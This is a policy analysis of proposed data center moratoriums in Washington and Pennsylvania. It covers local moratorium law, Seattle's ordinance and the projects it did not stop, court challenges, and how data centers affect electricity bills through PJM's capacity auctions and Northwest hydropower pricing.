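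Columbia Riverkeeper's report covers more than 100 data centers at various stages of development in 12 Washington and Oregon counties along the Columbia River. Their power and water use would strain both states' renewable energy goals and threaten fish, according to Columbia Basin Bulletin's *Columbia Riverkeeper Issues Report On Power/Water Use For Developing Data Centers*. A Washington moratorium would not apply in the Oregon counties. In August, four Oregon lawmakers and two candidates proposed a three-year pause for their state, according to News-Register's *Lawmakers propose moratorium on large data centers in Oregon* (2026).

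In Pennsylvania, Food & Water Watch published a report on the harms of hyperscale data centers. Ginny Marcille-Kerslake, an organizer for the group, drew on the report in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. lawmakers must pass a full moratorium on hyperscale data centers*. She wants regulators to use the moratorium to decide whether data centers can coexist with residents' needs before considering how.

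These reports give reasons to worry about fast growth, but their findings would support a one-year or five-year pause about as well as a three-year one.

### Does the state need three years?

Campaigners argue that officials cannot write good rules while approvals continue. Muth told Grid that applications were bombarding places like Archbald and leaving local governments scrambling for experts. PennFuture, a Pennsylvania environmental group, similarly argued in March that companies can build data centers faster than decision-makers can respond, according to PA Environment Daily's *PennFuture Calls For A Statewide Pause On A.I. Data Center Development* (2026).

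Washington has already studied data centers while construction continued, so a moratorium isn't strictly necessary for that. Governor Bob Ferguson set up a data center workgroup in February 2025 and gave it until December 1 (Washington Governor's Office, *Governor Bob Ferguson signs Executive Order establishing a data center workgroup*). It finished its discussions in early November, after about nine months, with 31 findings and eight recommendations. In *Reflections on the Data Center Workgroup*, Zachariah Baker, a member from the NW Energy Coalition, called the recommendations a decent start but said more was needed.

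In 2026, Washington's legislature passed SB 5982, which holds data centers and other large customers to the same clean energy deadlines as utilities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Washington Legislature Punts Comprehensive Data Center Legislation to Next Year* (2026). Pennsylvania's disclosure rule also passed without a moratorium.

The more ambitious bills failed for lack of votes, which three more years of study would not necessarily have changed. Washington's HB 2515 died in the Senate after intense lobbying by companies including Amazon and Microsoft. Pennsylvania's House passed nine bills on technology and data centers, but the Senate had not acted on them by August, as state representative Liz Hanbidge complained (Hanbidge, in *Data Centers*). A leading Republican senator had said in May that the chamber should not be looking at individual data center bills yet (Huangpu, 2026,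 *What's next for data centers in Pa.?*).

Campaigners have a better argument about timing. Nearly two years after Ferguson ordered the study, Washington still had no comprehensive rules, and developers could still get projects approved under the old ones. Those data centers may operate for decades, and new siting rules are difficult to apply once they are built. At that pace, a one-year pause could easily end before the legislature acted, which supports a term of two years or more if the state wants its rules to apply to projects now in the queue.

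A pause might also push companies to accept rules they dislike. They benefit from delaying a bill while approvals continue, but during a pause the delay costs them money. If the pause has a fixed end date, this pressure weakens as the date approaches because companies can wait for it to end. A pause that lasts until the rules pass maintains the pressure, but it gives people who want no data centers a reason to block every set of rules.

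PennFuture wants the second kind, with no data center development until Pennsylvania protects natural resources, keeps existing customers from subsidizing the industry, requires data centers to secure their power before connecting, and promotes new clean energy. Somebody would have to decide when a law had met those conditions. Muth, for example, dismissed a regulatory bill that the House passed in March as "more performative than impactful," although she thought its ratepayer protections were okay.

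Muth's own account gives some support to critics who call three years arbitrary. She told Grid that she chose the length knowing that other lawmakers might shorten it. She did not propose a ban because she thought the legislature would not pass one. Broadband Breakfast's *Pennsylvania Senate Advances Bill Allowing 18-Month Data Center Moratoriums* (2026) reports that other Pennsylvania bills would have allowed local pauses as short as 180 days. Nobody in either state seems to have published a timetable showing which studies and rules would fill the 36 months.

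Opposition to a pause also crosses party lines. April Berg, a progressive Democrat in Washington's House, urged fellow legislators in July to avoid bans and write smart regulations (Skibell, 2026, in *Meet the progressive Democrat bucking data center moratoriums*). Donald Kimball of the Washington Policy Center, a free-market think tank, says that stopping data center development in the US is not a serious solution (Kimball, in *A Data Center Moratorium Won't Solve the Problems Proponents Say It Will*).

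A three-year pause would also end some projects permanently. Time to market and permitting timelines are among the factors that matter most in choosing a site in Washington, according to workgroup findings published by the Washington State Department of Revenue (2025). Some companies would wait, but others would build elsewhere.

New York's governor issued an order in July that stops state permits for up to one year while officials develop siting, energy and environmental standards, according to McGuireWoods (2026). SB 1359 would set a three-year pause without assigning officials any work to complete during it.

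## Why ask the state when cities and townships control land use?

Campaigners in the two states turn to their legislatures for different reasons. Washington's cities and counties can already pause data centers, and several did so in the summer of 2026, but each pause applies only within that city or county. Pennsylvania's municipalities cannot pause development, because the state Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that the legislature had never given them that power.

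### Washington's cities and counties can pause on their own

A Washington city or county can adopt a moratorium first and hold the public hearing up to 60 days later. If the hearing came first, developers who learned of the proposed moratorium would have a strong reason to file applications before it started.

The main statute, RCW 36.70A.390, is part of Washington's Growth Management Act. It allows a moratorium to last six months, or up to a year if the local government has a work plan for studies that need the extra time. The government can then renew the moratorium for six months at a time if it holds another hearing and makes written findings before each renewal. There is no limit on the number of renewals. Three other statutes, RCW 35.63.200, RCW 35A.63.220 and RCW 36.70.795, set the same time limits for cities and counties acting under other planning laws.

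A city could therefore match the three-year moratorium that campaigners want from the state, but it would have to pass a one-year moratorium and renew it four times, with a hearing each time.

Local governments seldom used this power on the industry before 2026. In April, the online catalogue *Washington Moratoria* listed 11 infrastructure moratoriums in the state's history, of which ten had ended and one was pending. By the end of August, at least six local governments had paused data centers. Seattle acted on June 9, and Spokane followed on June 22 with a one-year halt on data center building permits (City of Spokane, *Spokane City Council Passes One-Year Moratorium on Data Centers*, 2026). Federal Way, south of Seattle, adopted a one-year pause by early July, after nearby Burien had passed one (Josie, *Federal Way passes 1-year moratorium on data centers*, 2026). The small city of Cle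 Elum and surrounding Kittitas County adopted six-month pauses.

### Seattle's moratorium

In April 2026, residents learned from The Seattle Times that four companies had approached Seattle City Light, the city-owned electric utility, about building five large data centers. Together, the centers could have drawn 369 MW, enough for about 300,000 homes, according to the Seattle City Council's *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework* (2026). That is about a third of the 1,100 MW the city uses on average.

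Sundberg (2026) reported in *Seattle Advances Data Center Moratorium, Amid Public Backlash* that in late May the public still did not know the exact sites because City Light had signed nondisclosure agreements with the companies. By then two of the companies had withdrawn. The other two, Equinix and Prologis, were considering two projects in Seattle's SoDo industrial district and one in Tukwila, a separate city to the south. But the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said all five original proposals were in Seattle. If Sundberg is right about Tukwila, Seattle's council could not have stopped that project through zoning, even though City Light, the city's own utility, would have supplied the power.

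The Seattle City Council's *Ordinance 127447* (2026) bars anyone from applying to establish or expand a data center in any zone of the city, and bars city staff from accepting, processing or approving such applications. The council passed the moratorium 9–0. It took effect when Mayor Katie Wilson signed it on June 11, and it lasts until June 11, 2027, unless the council ends it early or renews it.

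The ordinance covers only facilities with a capacity above 20 megavolt-amperes (MVA), a unit close to a megawatt in practice. It also lets an operating data center add up to 20 MVA, so a 15 MVA building downtown could grow to 35 MVA during the moratorium. The council wanted to leave room for the growing data needs of existing businesses, hospitals, schools and government agencies.

Published comparisons of the threshold with household use differ. KIRO 7 equated 20 MVA with the demand of about 16,000 homes. Seattle City Light's *Getting Ahead of Data Center Power Demands* (2026) equates 10 MVA with 2,000 homes, or about 4,000 homes for 20 MVA. The utility does not explain its figure, but it may have used each home's peak demand instead of its average. KIRO 7's number is much closer to the usual conversion of about 850 homes per megawatt.

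Seattle's council also gave city departments a schedule.

| Due date | Department | Work |
|---|---|---|
| July 1, 2026 | Seattle City Light | Electricity rates and policy |
| October 30, 2026 | Seattle Public Utilities | Water rates and policy |
| January 2027 | Construction and Inspections | Zoning and development standards, for a council vote by March |
| February 1, 2027 | Sustainability and Environment | A framework for benefits that developers would provide to the community |

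The zoning proposal must treat large data centers differently from small and medium ones and consider minimum distances between them. The benefits framework must cover noise, heat, pollution and labor standards, and some of its terms may be voluntary. Ben Jones of 350 Seattle distrusts voluntary agreements. He told Sundberg they were "part of the national data center playbook" for avoiding ordinary enforcement.

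The first result came in July, when Seattle adopted City Light's new policy for data centers that request 10 MVA or more, half the moratorium's threshold. These customers must pay a higher rate, take full financial responsibility for the equipment needed to serve them, wait for service until the power supply is ready, and cut their use when demand peaks. The policy applies throughout the utility's territory, which includes parts of Tukwila, Burien and six other places outside Seattle.

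The moratorium probably deserves little credit for this policy because, according to the ordinance, the council already expected to consider a separate rate for large new customers in June. This lends some support to an August opinion piece, The Seattle Times' *Seattle's data center moratorium* (2026), which called the pause symbolic politics with real costs. The zoning rules will be a better test of the moratorium, because a city can change an electric rate for customers already connected but would struggle to move a building it approved before it had siting rules.

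If the council votes on zoning in March as planned, the vote will come about three months before the moratorium expires. Speakers at a public hearing on July 15 strongly opposed future AI data centers, and the city was considering a permanent ban, a renewal of the moratorium, or new regulations, according to KIRO 7's *‘Ban data centers entirely’* (2026).

### Projects that a local pause did not stop

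Two large projects entered Seattle's permit system just before the moratorium began. Digital Realty, a Texas company with more than 300 data centers worldwide, wants to replace a former Bed Bath & Beyond store downtown with a six-story building. The building would have four floors of data center, plus a lab, offices and shops, according to the technology news site GeekWire. The other project is a nine-story building in SoDo.

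Together, the two would add nearly 100 MW at peak, according to *Seattle's Historic Moratorium Didn't Stop This Data Center* (Krieg, 2026). That is about 5 percent of the city's peak demand and more than a quarter of the 369 MW that had alarmed residents in April. In October, 350 Seattle was urging the city to slow the downtown project by requiring more environmental review.

The projects could continue because of vested rights. In Washington, a developer who files a complete permit application can generally have it judged under the rules in force that day. Seattle's council passed its ordinance about three weeks after introducing it on May 19, and public debate had begun well before that. A council can shorten the time developers have to file under the old rules by adopting an emergency moratorium without warning, as the statute allows, but then residents have no say until afterward.

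Cle Elum's council acted much faster but may still have been too late. Blue Fern Development presented plans there for a 20 MW, 100,000-square-foot data center on July 28, and the council passed its emergency moratorium about three days later. Members wanted to study water use, noise, heat, power demand and emergency generators, according to the radio station KPQ. Puget Sound Energy, the local utility, supported the project and said it could easily serve the building, with the owners paying for any upgrades.

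Blue Fern kept planning the $200 million project. The site lies within Bullfrog Flats, a 1,100-acre development approved in 2002 with 75 acres zoned for light industry (Oladimeji, 2026, *Washington Officials Introduce Data Center Moratorium to Block 20MW Project*). An agreement with the city may entitle the developer to a review under older rules. In early August, officials were still working out whether their moratorium applied to the project that had prompted it. The city must also decide whether a data center counts as one of the industrial or commercial uses the agreement already permits.

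Nearly 4,500 people had signed a petition against the data center, partly because it is close to Cle Elum's schools. The petition will not help much if the 2002 agreement protects the project.

Kittitas County's moratorium covers only unincorporated land, which is land outside any city. Jones told Sundberg that 350 Seattle was interested in a countywide ordinance, but a county's zoning does not normally apply inside its cities, so each city would also have to agree.

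Some local governments do not want a pause. Walla Walla County's commissioners have much the same authority as Seattle's council, yet in November they indicated that Amazon's project would go ahead. In Klickitat County, developers have asked for about 15 times as much electricity as the five Seattle proposals combined. The county has 24,000 people and presumably far fewer planners than Seattle to study those requests.

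These gaps are the best argument for state action in Washington. A statewide law could stop developers from moving between jurisdictions and would not depend on the views of each council. But it would also overrule communities that had considered a project and wanted it. Seattle's leaders want state legislation too, though not necessarily a moratorium. On May 1, the Seattle Mayor's Office (2026) promised to press for state regulation in the 2027 session. It also promised a study of where data centers would go if Seattle restricted them permanently.

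### Why Pennsylvania townships cannot do the same

Pennsylvania's rule comes from a dispute over suburban growth. In July 1995, Hellam Township in York County imposed a one-year moratorium on new residential subdivisions, and on commercial and industrial development that the public sewer could not serve. The supervisors wanted time to revise the township's plan and development rules. They later extended the moratorium by two months.

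In August 1996, about two weeks before the new rules took effect, three landowners submitted development plans. The zoning officer rejected them, partly because of the moratorium. Two lower courts sided with the township, reasoning that the power to regulate land use implied the power to pause development while the rules changed.

The state Supreme Court disagreed in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam* (2001). Justice Zappala wrote for the majority that municipalities have only the powers the legislature grants them, expressly or by necessary implication. The Municipalities Planning Code, the state law on local zoning, does not mention moratoriums, so the court had to decide whether the power to write zoning rules includes the power to suspend them.

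The court held that a municipality's power to pass zoning ordinances does not include the power to impose a moratorium, for two reasons. The majority considered suspending a valid ordinance, to a landowner's detriment, a different act from passing a new one. Pennsylvania's courts had also treated the two powers as separate for decades. In 1949, they rejected Harrisburg's attempt to block apartment buildings while it wrote a zoning plan. In a 1971 case about a gas station, the court warned that a growing municipality could not call "time out" on all development. The Hellam landowners won the right to a decision under the old rules.

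Justice Newman dissented in *Naylor v. Township of Hellam*. She thought the code's broad purposes, including coordinated development, were enough to support a temporary moratorium. The majority acknowledged that many other states allow such moratoriums without express permission, but relied on Pennsylvania precedents.

The weakest part of the majority's reasoning is a factual claim it took from the 1949 case. Harrisburg had argued that without a pause, landowners could always defeat a new zoning plan by rushing in applications, and the court answered that experience had not shown this to be a serious problem. That may have been true of apartment buildings in 1949, but Digital Realty's filing in Seattle shows that data center developers do submit plans while a council is debating a pause. One such project can add tens of megawatts to a city's demand.

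Pennsylvania has a partial substitute, the pending ordinance doctrine. A municipality may refuse a building permit if it has already advertised a zoning change that would prohibit the building. But the doctrine does not apply to subdivision and land development plans, which large campuses normally need. The planning code entitles those applicants to a decision under the ordinances in force when they filed, as the law firm Babst Calland explains. In 2022, the Commonwealth Court applied this rule in favor of a developer who wanted to build a warehouse in Franklin County, according to the National Law Review's *Commonwealth Court Restricts the Pending Ordinance Doctrine*.

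A township that learns of a data center plan before it has written rules for data centers can review the plan, negotiate, and enforce its existing rules, but it cannot pause the process while it writes new ones.

### The duty to allow every lawful use

A Pennsylvania township cannot avoid the problem by permanently banning data centers, because its zoning must allow every lawful land use somewhere.

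Under this rule, a landowner can challenge a zoning code as exclusionary if it does not provide for data centers or allows them only on land where nobody could realistically build. A landowner who wins may get permission to build on their own site, even if officials would have chosen a different one. Developers can use the threat of a challenge to push a township to zone for data centers before residents have agreed that they want any.

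The planning code gives municipalities one short reprieve. A municipality that declares its own zoning ordinance invalid has up to 180 days to correct it, and the corrected ordinance is supposed to allow the use that the old one left out. The majority in the Hellam case cited this provision as evidence that the legislature knew how to authorize a temporary suspension when it wanted one.

A statewide moratorium would relieve townships of this pressure while it lasted, because the state would be preventing the approvals. The duty would return when the moratorium ended, and a township that had not used the three years to choose where to put data centers could then face the same lawsuits.

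### The 2026 bills to let municipalities pause

In 2001, the court said that anyone who wanted local moratoriums should ask the legislature. State representative Paul Friel, a Democrat from Chester County, did so in 2026 with HB 2496. The bill would let a municipality pause data center applications for up to 180 days by passing a resolution, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats' *New bill would create critical pause button for data center development*. The municipality could write or amend its zoning during the pause.

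The House approved the bill 201–1 on June 24, according to LevittownNow's *Data Center Moratorium, Framework Bills Voted Out Of PA House* (2026). Six days later, the Senate's Local Government Committee amended it to cover only new applications and passed it unanimously, the public broadcaster WITF (2026) reported.

The amendment weakened the bill considerably. Developers with applications on file could have continued, and others would have had a reason to file before a township voted. A township already facing several proposals would have gained time to prepare only for later ones.

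A rival Senate bill, SB 1345, went further: Jarrett Coleman, a Republican from the Lehigh Valley, proposed pauses of up to 18 months that would also cover pending applications, according to Wescoe (2026), in *Pa. Senate bill would let municipalities pause data center development*. The bill cleared the Senate Rules Committee 13–4 on July 11, Broadband Breakfast reported.

The extra year could matter. Hellam Township took more than 13 months to finish its new rules after imposing its moratorium, and Seattle gave itself about nine months to reach a zoning vote. A small borough with part-time officials might struggle to finish in 180 days, especially if it had to hire experts first.

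Neither bill is known to have become law. Hanbidge was still complaining in August that the Senate had not acted, and any bill not passed by November 30 expired with the session. If the House and Senate had agreed on a version, campaigners would have had a weaker case for a statewide halt, because townships could have imposed their own halts. The near-unanimous House vote suggests that lawmakers are much more comfortable letting townships decide on a halt than deciding themselves.

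### Would a statewide moratorium survive in court?

The Hellam decision would not be a serious obstacle to a state moratorium. The court objected to a township using a power it did not have, and it described the legislature's authority over municipalities as supreme. A developer might quote the court's 1971 warning that a local halt to all development would be "constitutionally impermissible," but that warning concerned municipalities, and a pause on one kind of building is much narrower. The court later invited the legislature to authorize moratoriums "with proper safeguards."

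Projects already in the queue would probably cause more litigation. Both states protect applicants by statute from later changes in local rules, but a legislature can write exceptions to its own statutes. SB 1359 would in effect create such an exception by freezing pending applications too. Developers who had bought land and paid for engineering under the old rules would likely argue that the change was unfair and unconstitutional. Those who held permits and had started building would have the strongest claims. A developer with an agreement like Blue Fern's could also cite the US Constitution's limits on state laws that impair contracts.

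Lawmakers could avoid many of these cases by exempting projects past a certain stage, but each exemption would let more construction continue. In Seattle, just two projects added nearly 100 MW.

Landowners might also ask for money. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and the Supreme Court has held that a regulation can be a taking if it goes far enough. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), landowners near Lake Tahoe sought compensation for two consecutive moratoriums that had kept them from building for 32 months. They asked the Court to rule that any temporary ban on all economic use of land is a taking.

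The court refused to require payment for every delay, reasoning that moratoriums are a common planning tool and that such a rule would push officials to decide too quickly. Courts must instead weigh the circumstances of each case, including the economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the nature of the government's action. The justices also warned, in a passage reprinted in *Chapter 23 Land Use Moratoria*, that moratoriums of more than a year may deserve "special skepticism." They accepted 32 months partly because a trial court had found that the agency reasonably needed that long to write its regional plan.

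A three-year moratorium would last four months longer than the Tahoe one but would restrict owners much less, since they could still build a warehouse or farm the land. That makes a general claim for compensation weak, though a developer who had paid a high price for a site because of its power connection might have a stronger one.

The state would be in a stronger legal position if it could show why it needed the time. The Tahoe agency needed it to write a plan. SB 1359 assigns no such work, so Pennsylvania would have little to tell a judge who asked why three years was reasonable. Many local moratoriums have similar weaknesses. *Moratorium Nation* (2026), a survey that also covers solar, wind and battery projects, examined 348 moratorium texts from across the country and found that fewer than one in four contained the legislative findings that courts expect. Seattle's ordinance has 13 paragraphs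 of findings and a dated work plan, and either state could copy that approach with little effort.

Congress could override a state moratorium, because valid federal law prevails over state law. But in March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to pause new AI data centers nationwide until Congress passes protections for workers, consumers and the environment. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine said the bill was widely considered unlikely to advance.

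## Do data centers raise other customers' electricity bills in the two states?

Data centers have already made electricity more expensive in Pennsylvania, largely because of forecasts about data centers that had not yet been built. In Washington, they can raise bills when a utility with cheap hydropower has to buy more expensive power to serve them. Existing customers share that cost unless the utility charges it to the new data centers.

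### How a forecast raises bills in Pennsylvania

Power plants in PJM's region sell both electricity and capacity, which is a promise to be available in a future year. PJM normally auctions capacity three years before the year it covers, which runs from June to May. The companies that supply homes and businesses pass the cost of capacity on to these customers.

PJM first forecasts the year's highest demand. Utilities report the large new customers they expect, and PJM adds their demand to the forecast, along with a reserve for heat waves and breakdowns. Plant owners then offer their capacity, and PJM accepts the cheapest offers first. Every plant it accepts receives the same price, including old plants whose owners would have settled for much less. When supply runs short, the price rises to a cap.

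Under these rules, a small increase in demand can raise costs a lot. *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a comparison of the 2026–27 auction with and without large new loads. Those loads increased the capacity PJM bought by 0.7 percent and the total bill by 82.1 percent. Almost all the extra money went to capacity PJM would have bought anyway.

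PJM expects data centers to account for 94 percent of new electricity demand over the next four years, according to WHYY's *Pennsylvania Gov. Shapiro signs wide-ranging executive order reining in data center development* (2026). In an August 2025 letter, PJM attributed a similar share of growth in peak demand to data centers, about 30 of the 32 gigawatts expected between 2024 and 2030. For the December 2025 auction, PJM (2025) raised its peak forecast by about 5.25 gigawatts, and data centers accounted for nearly 5.1 gigawatts of that increase.

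The price rose 833 percent in one year, as the Joint Consumer Advocates (2026), state offices that represent ratepayers, noted in May. It has stayed high since.

| Year beginning in June | Price per MW per day | Share of cost due to data centers | Yearly cost for an example household |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $28.92 | No estimate | $32 |
| 2025 | $269.92 | 64% | $296 |
| 2026 | $329.17 | 45% | $360 |
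| 2027 | $333.44 | 40% | $365 |
| 2028 | $325.00 | 38% | $356 |

The example household has an assumed draw of 3 kilowatts, or 0.003 MW, when demand on the grid peaks. That is two and a half times the average home's draw of 1.2 kilowatts, because people run their air conditioners on the hottest afternoons. At the old price, the household's capacity costs 0.003 × $28.92 × 365, or about $32 a year. At the newest price, it costs 0.003 × $325 × 365, or about $356 a year, an increase of about $27 a month.

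A real bill would differ somewhat. The sum leaves out the household's share of the reserve, which would add to the cost. But some suppliers own power plants or have long-term contracts, and PJM (2026) notes that the auction price does not affect the power they cover that way.

### How much of the increase is due to data centers?

The shares in the table come from Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, which calculates what each auction would have cost without data centers and compares this with the actual cost. It attributed $6.3 billion of the July 2026 auction's $16.4 billion cost to data centers, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Over the last four auctions, it attributed $29.4 billion to them, or 46 percent of the total cost.

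For the example household, 38 percent of $356 is about $135 a year, or $11 a month.

A second set of the monitor's figures gives a similar result. Utility Dive (2026) reported that data centers added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale electricity prices through the capacity market from January through July 2026. An average home uses about 10.5 megawatt-hours a year, so its share would be about $110 a year, or $9 a month. This is probably the better estimate for a typical home because it doesn't require guessing peak use.

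The data center share has fallen from 64 to 38 percent, but that doesn't mean the problem is easing. The price has reached the cap in each of the last three auctions, and more demand cannot push it above the cap. Without the cap, the July price would have been $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The example household would then have paid about $607 a year.

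Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro deserves some credit for the cap, which came from a settlement that followed his December 2024 complaint against PJM. The monitor estimates that the cap cut the cost of the December 2025 auction by $9.9 billion. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates wholesale power markets, has extended the cap through the auction for 2029–30. If it expires after that and supply is still short, customers could face the uncapped price.

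Capacity is only one part of the wholesale cost of electricity, which is itself only one part of a bill. Utility Dive (2026) reported that capacity made up about 16 percent of PJM's wholesale costs in 2025, up from 6.5 percent in 2024. The July 2025 auction raised the capacity price by about a fifth. PJM estimated that this would raise some customers' bills by 1.5 to 5 percent, according to Energy Central's *PJM's Latest Capacity Auction*. The price had jumped much more a year earlier, and in neighboring New Jersey, average bills rose by roughly 17 to 20 percent in 2025.

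Campaigners who blame data centers for the whole increase overstate their effect. The total wholesale price rose by about $37 per megawatt-hour, or 46 percent, between the first seven months of 2025 and the same months of 2026. Even if all of the $10.48 were new, it would explain less than 30 percent of that rise. Much of the rest came from the price of energy. Data centers probably pushed that up too, and the monitor says they have raised transmission costs, but the $10.48 includes neither effect.

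Even $9 a month matters to poorer households. Patrick Cicero of the Pennsylvania Utility Law Project told WHYY that almost 290,000 residents had their power shut off for nonpayment in 2025, 14 percent more than in 2024.

### Paying for data centers that may never open

Of the $6.5 billion in costs that the monitor attributed to data centers in the December 2025 auction, about $6.2 billion was for forecast demand from data centers that developers had not yet built, Utility Dive reported. Developers may still finish many of them before the year covered by the auction begins in June 2027, but customers pay for the capacity whether or not they do.

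PJM's forecasts of large loads for summer 2025 were too low in some zones and too high in others, according to a PJM comparison described by Lahvis and colleagues. Actual large loads were 14 percent above the forecast in northern Illinois and 12 percent above it in the Virginia utility Dominion's territory, two of PJM's largest data center markets. In three other zones, including that of the Pennsylvania utility PPL, none of the additional large loads in the forecast appeared.

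Utilities have since lowered their forecasts for large customers. After the July auction, PJM planned an emergency purchase of about 6,800 MW to cover a supply shortage. By November, it might need as little as 630 MW because of the lower forecasts, according to analysts at the investment bank Jefferies cited in Howland (2026), *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*. A cut of more than 90 percent in about four months would strongly support Shapiro's complaint that many of the proposals are speculative.

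PJM plans to hold its next capacity auction on December 9, 2026, for the year beginning in June 2029. In November, state ratepayer advocates and the market monitor asked it to wait, saying consumers could pay billions of dollars unnecessarily (Howland, in *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction*). PJM's board refused. Advocates from five states, including Pennsylvania, then took the request to FERC, according to Focal News' *Maryland, Four Other States Urge FERC to Delay PJM Capacity Auction* (2026). They want a separate auction for data centers so that the companies pay for the capacity they need.

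PJM replied that the change was too sweeping to make less than two weeks before the auction, and that uncertainty about data centers was no different from other uncertainty in its forecasts. The second claim is hard to accept when utilities have just revised their forecasts so much. PJM has a better argument about reliability. If it leaves data centers out and they open anyway, it may not have enough power plants under contract.

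Joseph Bowring, who heads Monitoring Analytics, also favors a separate auction. In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price increases caused by data centers. Bowring told Utility Dive that the companies cannot keep this promise under PJM's current rules. Even a company that wants to pay its full share cannot undo its effect on the price everyone else pays.

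### Other explanations for the high prices

Prices rise when demand grows faster than supply, and new supply has been slow to arrive. New gas plants have waited an average of 7.4 years for a grid connection agreement, according to a study cited by Lahvis and colleagues, while a data center can open within two or three years. The three main makers of large gas turbines have long backlogs, and a new gas plant may take five years or more. The July auction secured only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades, although PJM's forecast of peak demand had risen by about 2,000 MW since the previous auction.

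So far, high prices have mostly enriched the owners of existing power plants, although they are meant to attract new ones. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that only 7 percent of $163 billion in projected capacity payments through 2033 would support new supply.

Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *$12B of US ratepayers' money wasted on a modeling mistake*, consider the design of PJM's auction the main reason that bills rose. They spent six months reconstructing the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity it needs, and they estimate that errors in it cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, sells subscriptions to its own energy model, so it has a commercial interest in finding fault with PJM's.

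Both this estimate and the monitor's could be right. When supply is tight, removing a few thousand megawatts of demand lowers the price sharply, and so does adding that much supply or correcting an error of that size. The savings overlap, so adding them together would overstate the total. The monitor's figure is a good estimate of what customers would have saved without data centers, but it does not show that data centers were the only cause of high prices.

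### Could the lights go out?

PJM's last two auctions fell short of its reliability target, by 6,517 MW and then by 6,831 MW. The region as a whole had never fallen short before. PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes the shortfall to an "unprecedented surge in data center load" and supply chain delays.

For 2028–29, PJM has a reserve of 14.7 percent, below its target of about 20 percent, the level at which it would expect to run short of power only once in ten years. PJM says the shortfall leaves less room for error but does not necessarily mean that it will be unable to serve everyone. Lower forecasts from utilities suggest that the gap may be smaller than it looked in July.

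PJM had planned to take offers for the emergency purchase from September 30 to October 21, but postponed this after FERC, concerned about who would pay, approved only part of the plan (Howland, in *FERC chair slams PJM ‘mess’*). PJM has also asked FERC to let it respond to electricity shortages by cutting off data centers that don't bring their own power. If FERC agrees, households would be less likely to lose power, though they would still pay the auction price.

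Washington has no equivalent auction to measure a shortage, but its power system is also under strain. In the Northwest Power and Conservation Council's high scenario, demand from data centers and chip factories rises from 4,800 average megawatts in 2030 to 6,500 by 2046. The state's data center panel found that a lack of transmission lines, both over long distances and where large customers want to connect, was a major obstacle to bringing in more clean power.

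### How hydropower gets more expensive in Washington

Washington's utilities generally charge customers the average cost of their power. A utility with old dams or a contract for federal hydropower has a low average cost, but the supply of that power is limited. To serve a large new customer, it usually has to buy more expensive power from the market or a new plant. Washington also requires utilities to have a carbon-neutral supply by 2030, which limits how far they can rely on new gas plants.

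In a hypothetical example, a utility supplies 1,000 MW of hydropower at $35 per megawatt-hour. A new data center needs another 200 MW, which the utility buys at $80. The average price becomes (1,000 × $35 + 200 × $80) ÷ 1,200, or $42.50. If everyone pays the average, existing customers pay 21 percent more for power, although they use no more than before. An average home would pay about $79 more a year.

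The data center pays $42.50 for power that costs $80. Over a year of continuous use, other customers cover about $66 million of its costs. If the utility instead charges the data center $80, existing customers keep paying $35.

At these invented prices, the five data centers proposed in Seattle would have raised the city's average cost of power by about 32 percent if they had run at full power around the clock, adding 369 MW to the usual 1,100 MW. Seattle City Light's new rate for such customers is meant to prevent this.

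Seattle's electricity bills are going up with or without the five proposed data centers. In May, Food & Water Watch (2026) and 25 or so other groups wrote to the City Council that City Light had raised rates by more than 14 percent in four years and projected increases of 7 to 11 percent a year through 2032. Six increases of that size would leave rates 50 to 87 percent higher. The groups cite these figures to argue for a moratorium, but they don't say how much of the projected increase is due to data centers. The five proposed data centers can't have caused the past increases, since none has been built, but they would be a further burden on customers.

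Other customers still face risks even when a data center pays the full price of its power. Data centers can raise the price of power on the regional market, especially at peak times, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue panel, and then every utility that buys there pays more. A data center may also close or move before it has paid for the lines and plants that a utility built to serve it, leaving the remaining customers to pay. Long contracts and deposits can reduce that risk.

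### When a large customer lowers bills

A large customer can also make electricity cheaper for everyone else. Utilities have to maintain poles, wires and substations no matter how much power they sell, and a new customer that pays toward these costs leaves less for others to pay.

Suppose the invented utility also collects $20 per megawatt-hour for its grid, for a total of $55, and the data center needs no new lines. The grid cost falls to $16.67 because it is spread over 1,200 MW instead of 1,000. With the $42.50 for power, customers then pay $59.17, about 8 percent more than before, which is much less than the 21 percent increase in the cost of power alone. If the new power had cost less than $55 instead of $80, their bills would have fallen. In general, a new customer lowers other customers' bills when it pays more than it costs to serve.

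Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in 2025 that between 2019 and 2024, average electricity prices tended to fall after inflation in states where use grew quickly and rise in states where it shrank. This suggests that growth in demand doesn't always raise bills. But the researchers didn't separate data centers from other sources of growth, and the period they studied ended before PJM's capacity price jumped in June 2025. Utilities with spare power plants and lines can benefit from a new customer, but PJM no longer has spare plants and the Northwest is short of lines.

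The industry's promise to cover its own costs is therefore more convincing in Washington than in Pennsylvania, because a Washington utility can calculate what a data center costs to serve and charge it that amount. In PJM, the largest measured cost comes from data centers' effect on a shared price, which a fair local rate does not address.

### What would a pause in one state do to bills?

A pause in Pennsylvania would reduce demand in a market that covers thirteen states. If it lowered the capacity price, all 67 million people in PJM's region would share the savings, so Pennsylvanians would get only part of them.

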